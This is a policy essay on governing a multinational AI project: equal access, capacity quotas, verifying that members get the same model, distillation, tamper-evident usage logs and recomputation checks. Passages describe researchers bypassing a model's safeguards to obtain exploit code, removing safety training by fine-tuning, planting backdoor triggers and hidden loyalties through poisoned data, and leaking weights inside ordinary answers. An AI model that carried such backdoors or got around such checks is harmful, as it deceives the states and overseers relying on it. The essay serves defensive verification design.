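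Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived three days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including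 Americans.

The US government therefore ended the access, and Anthropic carried out the order under protest. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter cited national security without giving details. The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, independently reported Amazon's role. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

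Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the US government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of these and future models. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. The European Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA was testing it, and added that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

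Bloomberg also reports that Anthropic and the EU wrangled for months over the type and scope of access, so Washington did not cause all of this delay. The EU had little to bargain with. A Commission spokesman said that US export controls should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026), but no agreement obliged the United States to treat them equally. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy either. A treaty that protected only existing access would have helped the Europeans who had used Fable 5 for three days, but not ENISA, which had only been offered access.

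### Eight things that could be equal

"Access" covers at least eight separate things, and a host could be generous with some of them and stingy with others.

| What could be equal | How a partner could get less | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | It gets last year's model | All members use the same approved version |
| Release date | It gets each model months late | Nobody uses a new model before a common date |
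| Safeguards | It faces stricter filters | The same filters and admission tests apply to all |
| Speed | It waits longer, or the model reasons for less time | Waiting times and reasoning limits are the same |
| Computing quota | It runs out at busy times | A fixed formula divides the capacity |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose) | It cannot adapt the model to its own needs | All requests go through the same review |
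| Access to internals | It sees only the answers | Every member's auditors may inspect the weights |
| Use in building the next model | It cannot use the model for AI research | Members get equal research time or share the results |

ENISA was at a disadvantage on the first two, the version and the date. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ on the third, so a member could receive the same weights as its partners and still be unable to use them for the same work. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic notifies the user when this happens, but a dishonest host could send its partners' requests to an older model without telling them.

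A common release date would not be enough for equal access, because the developers can use a model as soon as they have trained it. If an American contractor spent three months using a new model to improve its methods before the other members received it, that head start would matter more than a delay in public release. The rule would have to cover internal use, or at least give researchers from every member state a place on the team with early access.

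A state that can fine-tune the model may also be able to remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Members would therefore have to review each other's fine-tuning data and test the resulting models, so a state could not adapt the model for secret military work without revealing something about that work to its partners.

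Equality between states does not require every user to have the same access. Toh and Jain propose tiers, with open access to weak models for education and recorded access to frontier models for vetted organisations. A joint project could use such tiers if a Portuguese power company and an American one had to pass the same test. The project would need an admissions body that no single member controlled.

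### Dividing the capacity at peak demand

Suppose a project has two members and can generate 100 million tokens per second. The large member paid for 90 percent of the machines and the small one for 10 percent. On a busy afternoon, the large member wants 120 million tokens per second and the small one 16 million. If someone attacks the small member's computer networks, its demand rises to 40 million.

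| Rule | Busy afternoon: large | Busy afternoon: small | Attack: large | Attack: small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, with unused capacity passed on | 84 | 16 | 60 | 40 |
| Shares by contribution | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Shares in proportion to requests | 88 | 12 | 75 | 25 |
| 20 guaranteed to each, the rest by contribution | 84 | 16 | 74 | 26 |

Under the contribution rule, the small member gets only a quarter of what it needs during the attack, while the large member gets three-quarters. Equal shares meet the small member's whole demand but leave the large member with half of what it wants from machines it mostly paid for. If the large member has 90 million people and the small one 10 million, equal shares give each resident of the small state six times as much capacity as each resident of the large one.

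Sharing in proportion to requests rewards members for exaggerating their needs. If the small member asked for 100 million tokens on the busy afternoon instead of 16 million, it would get about 45 million instead of 12 million. The large member would soon inflate its requests too.

The guaranteed minimum is probably easiest to agree on. Under it, the large member gets 6 million fewer tokens per second than under the contribution rule on the busy afternoon, and 16 million fewer during the attack. With more members, the guarantee has to be smaller. If Forethought's nine founders divided capacity by equity, the eight smaller ones would average 2.8 percent each, compared with 11 percent under equal shares. A guarantee of 5 percent each would commit 45 percent of the machines, and the founders could divide the rest by contribution.

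### One service or many copies

The members could avoid arguments over quotas by giving each member a full copy of the model to run on its own chips. Nobody could then cut a member off or slow down its service, and its confidential questions would not leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski count control over inference among the forms of independence that smaller states can realistically achieve, unlike training models at the leaders' pace.

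In exchange, the members would give up common control. An operator that hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that it can't do any of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from an open model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model would then be weak evidence of how the altered one behaves. Toh and Jain are writing about models that anyone can download, whereas a treaty could at least bind a few governments to promises that nobody could get from anonymous users.

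Full copies also make leaks harder to trace. The project could mark each member's copy with tiny changes to some of the weights, so that it could identify whose copy had leaked. However, two members could compare their copies, find the differences and obscure the marks. Marking would also give each copy a different digital fingerprint, and a member could not easily tell whether the changes to its copy only marked it or also made it worse.

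A member could instead run its copy in sealed hardware, under a lease that the partners keep renewing. This restores common control but also brings back the risk that they will cut the member off.

One compromise is to run the newest model as a common service and give each member a full copy of an older one. The value of that copy would depend on how good the freely downloadable models are. Woodward and Rogoyski report on a British-American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model with 2.8 trillion weights, from July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. An older version of a strong joint model could therefore be better for cyberdefence than anything freely available,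 but its greater capability would also make it dangerous if it leaked.

### Intelsat and Eurodif

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought based its plan, ran a common service and put its members' rights in writing. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, under which members invested capital and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to all inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Intelsat also had rules against price discrimination. When competition later forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too.

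Voting shares followed usage, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent, partly because the formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. An AI project that based votes or quotas on usage would have similar arguments, for example about whether to count AI agents that run all night on a company's internal research.

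Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent of the votes beyond the American share, which gave the smaller members some protection. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it if those three sided with the United States. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

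The United States had accepted from the start that the members would renegotiate these terms. The new agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40 percent and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat by 1979. This is encouraging for the small members of an AI project because it shows a dominant partner can keep a promise to give up power. But the United States needed foreign ground stations, or at least permission to build them, to make its satellites useful abroad. An AI service needs only an internet connection at the other end, so the partners would have less to bargain with unless they supplied something else, such as chip-making equipment.

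Equal access to Intelsat's service also did not include help building a rival. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie communications satellites in the 1970s, they depended on American rockets, and the United States agreed to launch them only for experimental use. This encouraged the Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane.

Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, is a less encouraging precedent. France founded it in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and built its plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and Iran took over its 10 percent stake through a joint holding company with France. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion for construction and expected a tenth of the enriched uranium.

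After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later asked for its uranium, but France refused. After years of legal disputes, France agreed in 1991 to settle the debt for a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant, which ran until 2012.

Iran had walked away from Eurodif first, so France did not simply cheat its partner. But the case shows that a shareholder may have a claim to money without a way to get the product. France had the plant on its territory and did not share the enrichment technology, so Iran could neither collect the uranium nor use what it had learned to make it elsewhere. Iranian officials have since used the affair to argue that their country must enrich uranium itself. An AI treaty should therefore make the right to use the model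 independent of equity, and specify what happens after a missed payment or a change of government. For example, a country that pays late might lose part of its quota after six months rather than all access.

### Checking that the model is the same

A member can check what it is getting in two ways, the first of which relies on the hardware. A fingerprint identifies the approved weights, and attestation shows that the machine answering the member's questions has loaded them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can use the same weights, so the check also has to cover the filters, the limits on reasoning, the instructions the operator adds to each request, and any rule that sends requests to a weaker model.

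The project could also hide from the host which member sent each request. Each member would receive anonymous single-use tickets for its quota and send encrypted requests through a shared relay. The host could not easily slow down Japan's requests if it could not tell which ones came from Japan. The text of a request might still reveal its origin, but only the approved software inside the protected machine could read it, and the members would have inspected that software for unequal treatment.

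The second way is to compare answers, which works even if nobody trusts the hardware. A language model's output is partly random, so a single different answer proves nothing, and a member needs many samples. In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues compared the answers of commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models with those of the original weights, and found statistically detectable differences in 11 of 31 services. These differences can have innocent causes, such as compressing the weights to save money.

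How many questions a member needs depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect. If one service answers a fraction p₁ of the questions correctly and the other a fraction p₂, the number of questions for each service is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A member needs about 1,100 questions per service to distinguish a success rate of 80 percent from one of 75 percent, and about 25,600 to distinguish 80 percent from 79 percent. Members can therefore detect a five-point reduction in an afternoon, but a host that lowers their success rate by one point could go unnoticed for some time.

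A host might also recognise the test questions and take special care with them. To prevent this, members could write their own questions, mix them with ordinary requests and swap accounts. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, could each send half their questions through the other's account. If the Japanese account got worse answers regardless of who wrote the questions, the problem would probably be the service, not the questions.

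### The same model, but loyal to one member

All these checks can succeed even if the model favours one member. Suppose someone has trained it to write secure code except when the code mentions a component that only the Dutch power grid uses. Every member runs the same file with the same fingerprint and would get the same flawed code from the same request, but only the Netherlands has a reason to make that request.

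Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a simple version in 2024 by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models.

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one request in ten million sets off the behaviour, 100,000 random tests have about a 1 percent chance of hitting it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a trigger in a classifier, a model that sorts data into categories, that nobody can find by querying the model in any practical amount of time. The trigger works like a secret digital signature.

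Members have a better chance of finding hidden changes to the model if they can examine its weights and training data. In an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This is good evidence for giving every member that access, although four teams is a very small sample and an intelligence service would probably hide its changes more carefully.

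Any member that contributes training data, not just the host, could try to plant a hidden loyalty in the model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and that the number hardly changed with the size of the model. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a hidden loyalty may need more documents. Even so, the members would need to know where every training document came from and let others review it before training.

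### Copying through the front door

A member with lawful access can also distil the model by training its own model on the answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed in January 2025 that this can take little data. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, and they acquired much of R1's ability in mathematics and programming.

If each example is 5,000 tokens long, 800,000 examples total 4 billion tokens. The public service imagined earlier produces 100 billion tokens a day, so a member that accounts for 5 percent of its traffic receives 5 billion. That member could collect the whole set in less than a day, or spread the collection over a year and use about 0.2 percent of its tokens. A quota low enough to prevent this would make the service useless for normal work.

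The resulting model would usually be weaker than the original, and the member would need a good starting model and chips to train it. But the resulting model would be completely outside the members' joint control.

The project could make distillation harder by releasing less information with each answer. Many services hide the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used such probabilities to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 each. Services can also hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning is especially useful for training another model. Both measures also withhold information that honest users could use. A hospital could use the probabilities to judge how certain the model is, and an engineer may want to read the reasoning before trusting a calculation.

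A ban on training with the model's answers would also rule out useful projects. A small member state might want a compact model in its own language, or one that runs in ambulances without a network connection, and distillation is a cheap way to make either.

Monitoring is the remaining option. Anthropic required its customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and admitted that this hurt its relations with them. Ministries would be even less willing to let a foreign host keep their questions. Automatic filters also make mistakes. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Distillation would be harder to filter, because each question may be ordinary and only the overall pattern suspicious.

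The project could remove some of the legitimate reasons for distillation by making small models, with agreed safeguards, for any member that asked. A member that still collected the shared model's answers in bulk would then find it harder to claim that it only wanted a small model for a purpose such as running its ambulance service.

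## Usage logs that members can check

Quotas, common release dates and limits on distillation only work if the members know who has used the model and how much. But the host government can order the data centre's operator to alter its usage records. Cryptographers have had a good defence against altered records since 1979, when Ralph Merkle invented the hash tree. It is much harder to detect use that the operator never recorded, or to check a log whose users want to keep their questions secret.

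### What the log should record

The log needs an entry for each request that records the member's account, the time, the fingerprints of the weights and settings, the number of tokens read and written, and the chip time. Chip time matters because two answers of the same length can take very different amounts of computing. Commercial providers already measure much of this, but their customers can't check the figures. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four report token use for every request and count reasoning tokens separately.

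The log also needs an entry whenever someone decrypts the weights, trains them further, installs a new version or moves a copy to another site. Each entry should list the people who approved the step and the fingerprints of the weights before and after it. These entries are rare and contain nothing about a member's questions, so every member can read them in full.

### How a hash tree exposes changes

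A hash here is a 32-byte fingerprint, the same kind the members already use for the weights. Suppose the log has eight entries. The operator's software hashes each one, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. It does the same with the four results, and again with the last two. The final hash, called the root, depends on every entry. The operator signs and dates the root and sends it to all members.

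Japan can then check that the log contains entry 3 without downloading the rest. The operator sends Japan the hashes of entry 4, of the pair 1–2 and of the group 5–8. Japan hashes its own copy of entry 3 and combines the result with each of those hashes in that order. The final result should match the signed root. To hide a change or deletion, the operator would have to find other data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

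Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this proof. For a log of about a billion entries (2³⁰), the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The public service imagined earlier, at 100 billion tokens a day, would produce a billion entries in three days if answers averaged 300 tokens. After a year the log would have about 120 billion entries, and a proof would need 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes.

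Members can also check that a later log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose Japan saved the root when the log had six entries and now receives a new root for eight. The operator sends three hashes, covering entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Japan combines the hash for 1–4 with the hash for 5–6 and should get the old root. It then combines the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, combines the hash for 1–4 with the result, and should get the new root. If the operator had rewritten any of the first six entries, no three hashes would give both roots.

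### When members see different logs

An operator could still keep two complete logs. A host that used more than its quota could show Japan a log in which Canada had used the missing capacity, and show Canada a log in which Japan had. Each log would pass both tests because it is internally consistent.

The same problem arises in Certificate Transparency, a public system of hash-tree logs that protects web browsing. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as a bank or an email service. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's websites, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Google then proposed that authorities enter their certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested.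 In September 2015 Google's staff used the logs to find an unauthorised certificate for google.com from an authority that belonged to Symantec, an American security company.

*CertLedger* (2018) explains how a dishonest log operator could defeat this system. The operator adds the false certificate to a second tree and shows that tree only to the victim. The victim's browser receives a valid proof that the log contains the certificate, while the website's owner searches the genuine tree and finds nothing. People can expose the trick by comparing the roots they have received, since different trees will have different roots.

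This is awkward on the web, where billions of browsers would have to exchange roots. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that network equipment such as routers collect the signed roots that pass through it. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a protocol for exchanging roots and proves that it prevents split logs if the hash function and the log's own proofs are secure. Browser makers have also spread trust among several log operators. *F-PKI* (2021) reports that Chrome required evidence from at least one log run by Google and one run by another operator, so the operators would have had to collude to hide a certificate.

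Nine governments can compare roots much more easily. Each would run a witness, a small computer that stores the last root, checks that the next one extends it, and then signs the new one. Members would accept a root only if at least six witnesses had signed it. Any two groups of six out of nine have at least three witnesses in common, so an operator with two logs would need at least three witnesses to sign both. Their signatures on conflicting roots would be proof of cheating. The witnesses should exchange roots over connections that the host does not control, such as the governments' own embassy links.

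### What a valid log can leave out

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, expect browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log, which would force certificate authorities to log all their certificates. A joint project could apply the same rule to its members' requests, and software in Tokyo could discard any answer that arrived without proof of its log entry. But the rule would not force a host to log its own secret use of the model, because the host does not need anyone else to accept those answers. All nine witnesses could sign every root of a log that covered only half of what the machines had done.

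The members could try to account for all computing time. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and the log should record each one as inference, training, testing, repairs or idle time. But even a small gap could hide a lot of secret use. If the members cannot account for 5 percent of those hours, the host may have had the equivalent of 5,000 chips to itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes 2,000 tokens per chip per second for a large cluster. At that rate, 5,000 chips would produce 864 billion tokens a day, more than eight times the output of the imagined public service. Power meters could help distinguish idle chips from busy ones, although Ansari found no provider that measures electricity use per request.

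Attestation lets the members release the key to the weights only to approved software. If that software writes a log entry before it sends each answer, nobody can use the weights on those machines without leaving a record. This protection fails if the host defeats the hardware's security, and it does not cover a stolen copy run elsewhere. Ansari considers attested inference feasible within two to three years, but rates none of the twenty oversight methods in the study as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the servers itself.

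Cankaya and colleagues propose a check that does not need a processor both sides trust. Inspectors would tap every cable between the chips and the outside world, but they would receive only hashes of the data passing through, and the host would keep the data itself. They could later pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data in a separate secure facility, which would check that it came from a declared job. Optical splitters copy the light in a fibre, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere. Where the equipment needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the two devices combine them so that neither side controls the result.

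The taps detect a secret job's results only if they leave the building, so inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had connected a terminal or a drive behind the taps. Someone who controls the servers could also hide the weights in ordinary answers, where a record of exports would not show them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that recomputing the answers could slow such a leak more than 200-fold. Even with that check, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Nobody has built their device, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

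### Recomputing answers

A checker can test whether a log entry is true by running the same question through the approved model and comparing the results. This is faster than producing the original answer because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

The difficulty is rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they process together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model, asked the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off, gave 80 different answers.

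*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing only the largest numbers in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least. For every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest numbers and stores the formula of a curve that passes through them. The formula takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of numbers. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the checker used different chips. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on untrusted computers, reports that TOPLOC checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

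However, a dishonest operator could write any text, run it through the correct model and record the matching numbers. TOPLOC would accept the text even though the model never produced it. Karvonen and colleagues prevent this by also checking the random choices. To choose the next token, many systems give every candidate a score, add a random number to each score and pick the highest total. If "ship" scores 5.0 and "boat" 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5, the totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the software picks "boat". The software generates all its random numbers from one number, called the seed, so a checker who knows the seed gets the same totals apart from rounding. If the operator reported "ship", the checker records a gap of 0.2. In honest answers, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, so there are few gaps.

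A single gap is not proof, so the checker averages over many tokens. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, this method needed about 300 tokens to detect four-bit compression of a model's weights almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to eight bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers allowed for several types of chip, the basic version could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in their largest model, which had 30 billion weights. A second version compares only a compressed record of the model's internal numbers. It detected four-bit compression after two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It works without the seed but, like TOPLOC, cannot check the random choices, so the researchers recommend using both versions where confidence matters most.

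Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the checker can often demand an exact match. The checker can reproduce the rounding exactly if the log records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of simultaneous requests varies from moment to moment, so the extra record-keeping is negligible. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors. For one block of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. Members could therefore check the output of American AI chips without owning any. But most frontier models have a more complicated structure than the one Cankaya tested, and the results do not cover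 training.

Fine-tuning is harder to check because each step changes the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the operator record intermediate results throughout fine-tuning, so that a checker can recompute chosen blocks inside protected hardware. Members could use this method to check log entries that describe changes to the model.

All these methods require a checker with access to the weights, which no member of a joint project may hold alone. The members would have to run the checks on a separate sealed machine that several of them supervised. They could avoid this by using cryptographic proofs, which anyone can verify without seeing the weights. But these proofs have been slow to produce, and Karvonen and colleagues cite a time of about 800 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

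Newer systems save work by proving only a sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), auditors pose as ordinary users and then demand proofs for their own requests. The operator stores about one kilobyte per token to make this possible. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers of models with up to 70 billion weights, but a false calculation in another layer can go unnoticed. *TensorCommitments* (2026) claims that its lighter checks add less than 1 percent to the operator's work. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to give commercial services proofs that reveal neither the weights nor the number of layers. Such a proof would show that the operator has a correct calculation for the answer, but not which chip performed it.

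### How many checks are enough

Recomputation only tests logged requests. To find unlogged ones, the members have to draw their sample from an independent source, such as the hashes of the data centre's traffic, and check whether each item has a log entry. They should choose the sample at random after the witnesses have signed the root, so that the operator cannot prepare for it.

If a share p of the records is false or missing from the log, and the members check k records, their chance of finding at least one bad record is

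1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This assumes that each check gives the right result.

| Share of bad records | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 27% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

The total number of requests hardly affects the work of checking, so a large service can be checked with little computing power. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests of average length a day would take the raw computing power of about three server processors. Reproducing the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as much.

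Sampling works well against a host that cheats on a large scale. The imagined public service answers about 333 million requests a day. If the host falsified one in a thousand, or about 333,000 a day, members making 3,200 checks a day would probably catch it on the first day. But if the host secretly made 300 requests a day, perhaps to prepare a cyberattack, they would have only about an 8 percent chance of catching it in a month.

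False alarms are another reason to prefer exact recomputation. If one in a thousand records is bad, a sample of 3,200 contains about three bad ones. A method with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would also flag about 32 valid records, and the members would have to investigate them all. A flag from such a method would therefore be too weak a basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

### Keeping members' questions secret

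Members will want to hide some of their questions from each other. A request about a particular submarine or a suspected spy could reveal what an intelligence service knows. Even the timing can give something away, since a sudden rise in a defence ministry's use at three in the morning suggests a crisis. The members could limit what the log reveals in three ways:

| Method | What the partners learn | What they cannot see |
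|---|---|---|
| Quantities only | How much each member used, and of which version | The content and purpose of requests, and whether the answers were genuine |
| Sealed records | Nothing until a quorum opens a record, then its full content | Misuse that gives nobody a reason to open the record |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a request met certain rules | Anything the rules do not cover |

A log of how much each member uses the model is enough to enforce quotas. If the operator publishes only daily totals for each member, the log also hides when individual requests were made. Totals work with the anonymous tickets described earlier because members only need to know how many tickets each of them has used.

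The log can hide the size of each request while letting everyone check the total, using a method Torben Pedersen published in 1991. Suppose Japan makes two requests that use 3 and 4 units of computing. The software publishes 8³ × 66² and 8⁴ × 66⁵ modulo 103, which are 13 and 23. The exponents 2 and 5 are random numbers that only Japan and the protected software know. At the end of the day, Japan announces that it used 7 units and that its random numbers add up to 7. Anyone can multiply 13 by 23 to get 93 modulo 103, and check that 8⁷ × 66⁷ also gives 93. This confirms the total, but nobody else knows how it was divided between the two requests. Real systems use much larger numbers, because with numbers this small Japan could find a false total that also passed the test.

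Members cannot tell from quantities whether one of them has broken a rule about how it may use the model, or is collecting answers for distillation. They would need to see the questions and answers. The software could encrypt these with the members' joint public key, so that only a quorum could open them. Under Forethought's rule, six founders could investigate a suspected violation, but any four could block the investigation to protect a guilty ally. Six founders could also agree to read another founder's military requests, and if they already had the encrypted file, that founder could not detect or prevent this.

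The members could reduce this danger by letting a sealed machine open randomly chosen records, recompute the answers and report only whether they matched the records. Cankaya and colleagues plan a similar way to hide the content from inspectors. No person would see a record unless it failed the check and a quorum voted to open it. An intelligence service would still have to trust the machine with its questions for as long as the encrypted records existed, and it could never be sure that its partners had deleted every copy.

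A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Japan could prove that it stayed within its quota, or that the approved model answered its request, without disclosing any of the conversation. Proofs about totals take little computation, but proofs about the model's answers are still slow, and Ansari places them in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research. The statement must also be precise enough for a computer to test, such as "Version 5 produced this answer." "This request did not help to plan an attack" is too vague. The members could use a program to classify requests as permitted or forbidden and prove that it classified each one as permitted, but the proof would not show whether those classifications were correct.

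An intelligence service might accept daily totals for all its requests but refuse to let even a sealed machine open its records. The members could then let it run classified requests on its own copy of an older model, as suggested earlier for equal access. That would protect its secrets, but its partners could not check how it used that copy.

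## What joint custody costs in speed and safety research

Logs, sealed machines and shared keys slow a project down in two ways. They use computing power, and they make researchers wait for permission.

Computing power is the easier loss to make up. Encrypted computation is far too slow for a frontier model, but sealed hardware lengthens each training step by only about 12 percent on a single server, and probably by more across thousands of servers. A 12 percent slowdown would add about 11 days to a 90-day training run, and the members could recover most of that time by buying more chips. Developers without partners also accept losses of this size. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began monitoring its models' internal activity and actions much more closely. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent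 of the inference computing it covers.

Adding chips does not shorten the wait for a government's consent. If 100,000 chips sit idle for a day while a government reviews a request, the project loses 2.4 million chip-hours, or $4.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

### How long nine members take to agree

Suppose that an operation needs the consent of six of nine founders, as under Forethought's rule for decrypting the weights. Each founder approves within a day with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them approve is C(9,k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k founders from nine. Adding up the chances for six, seven, eight and nine approvals gives

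0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.914

The next table compares this with two stricter rules, with waits counted in whole days. The calculations assume that a founder who has not answered has the same chance of approving on each later day.

| Rule | Consent within a day | Average wait | Fifty decisions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | 91% | 1.1 days | 54 days |
| Six of nine, including the United States | 75% | 1.3 days | 65 days |
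| All nine | 13% | 2.3 days | 113 days |

Governments' decisions are not independent, because allies follow each other's lead and several governments may be on holiday at once. If three founders are absent or opposed, the other six must all agree, and the chance of consent within a day falls to 26 percent. If four refuse, consent is impossible until one of them changes its position. A six-of-nine rule therefore adds little delay on an ordinary day but can cause long delays or deadlock in a serious dispute.

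How much a delay matters depends on how fast other developers progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a project that stopped work for ten such decisions a year would fall about 0.4 points behind. Fifty decisions would put it about 2 points behind, and a four-month dispute nearly 5. The loss would be larger if the project used each model to help build the next, because a delay to one model would also delay work on the next.

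### Which operations need a vote

The number of votes matters more than how long each one takes. Meta's training run for Llama 3 is an extreme example, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If every restart had needed approval from six of nine governments, waiting for the votes would have taken about 455 days.

Abecassis and colleagues point out that developing each generation of models takes several training runs, many experiments and quick retries after failures. They warn against the lengthy consensus procedures that have held back some earlier multinational projects. They propose that member states supervise the partnership while appointed leaders run it with considerable freedom, but they do not specify which decisions the members would keep.

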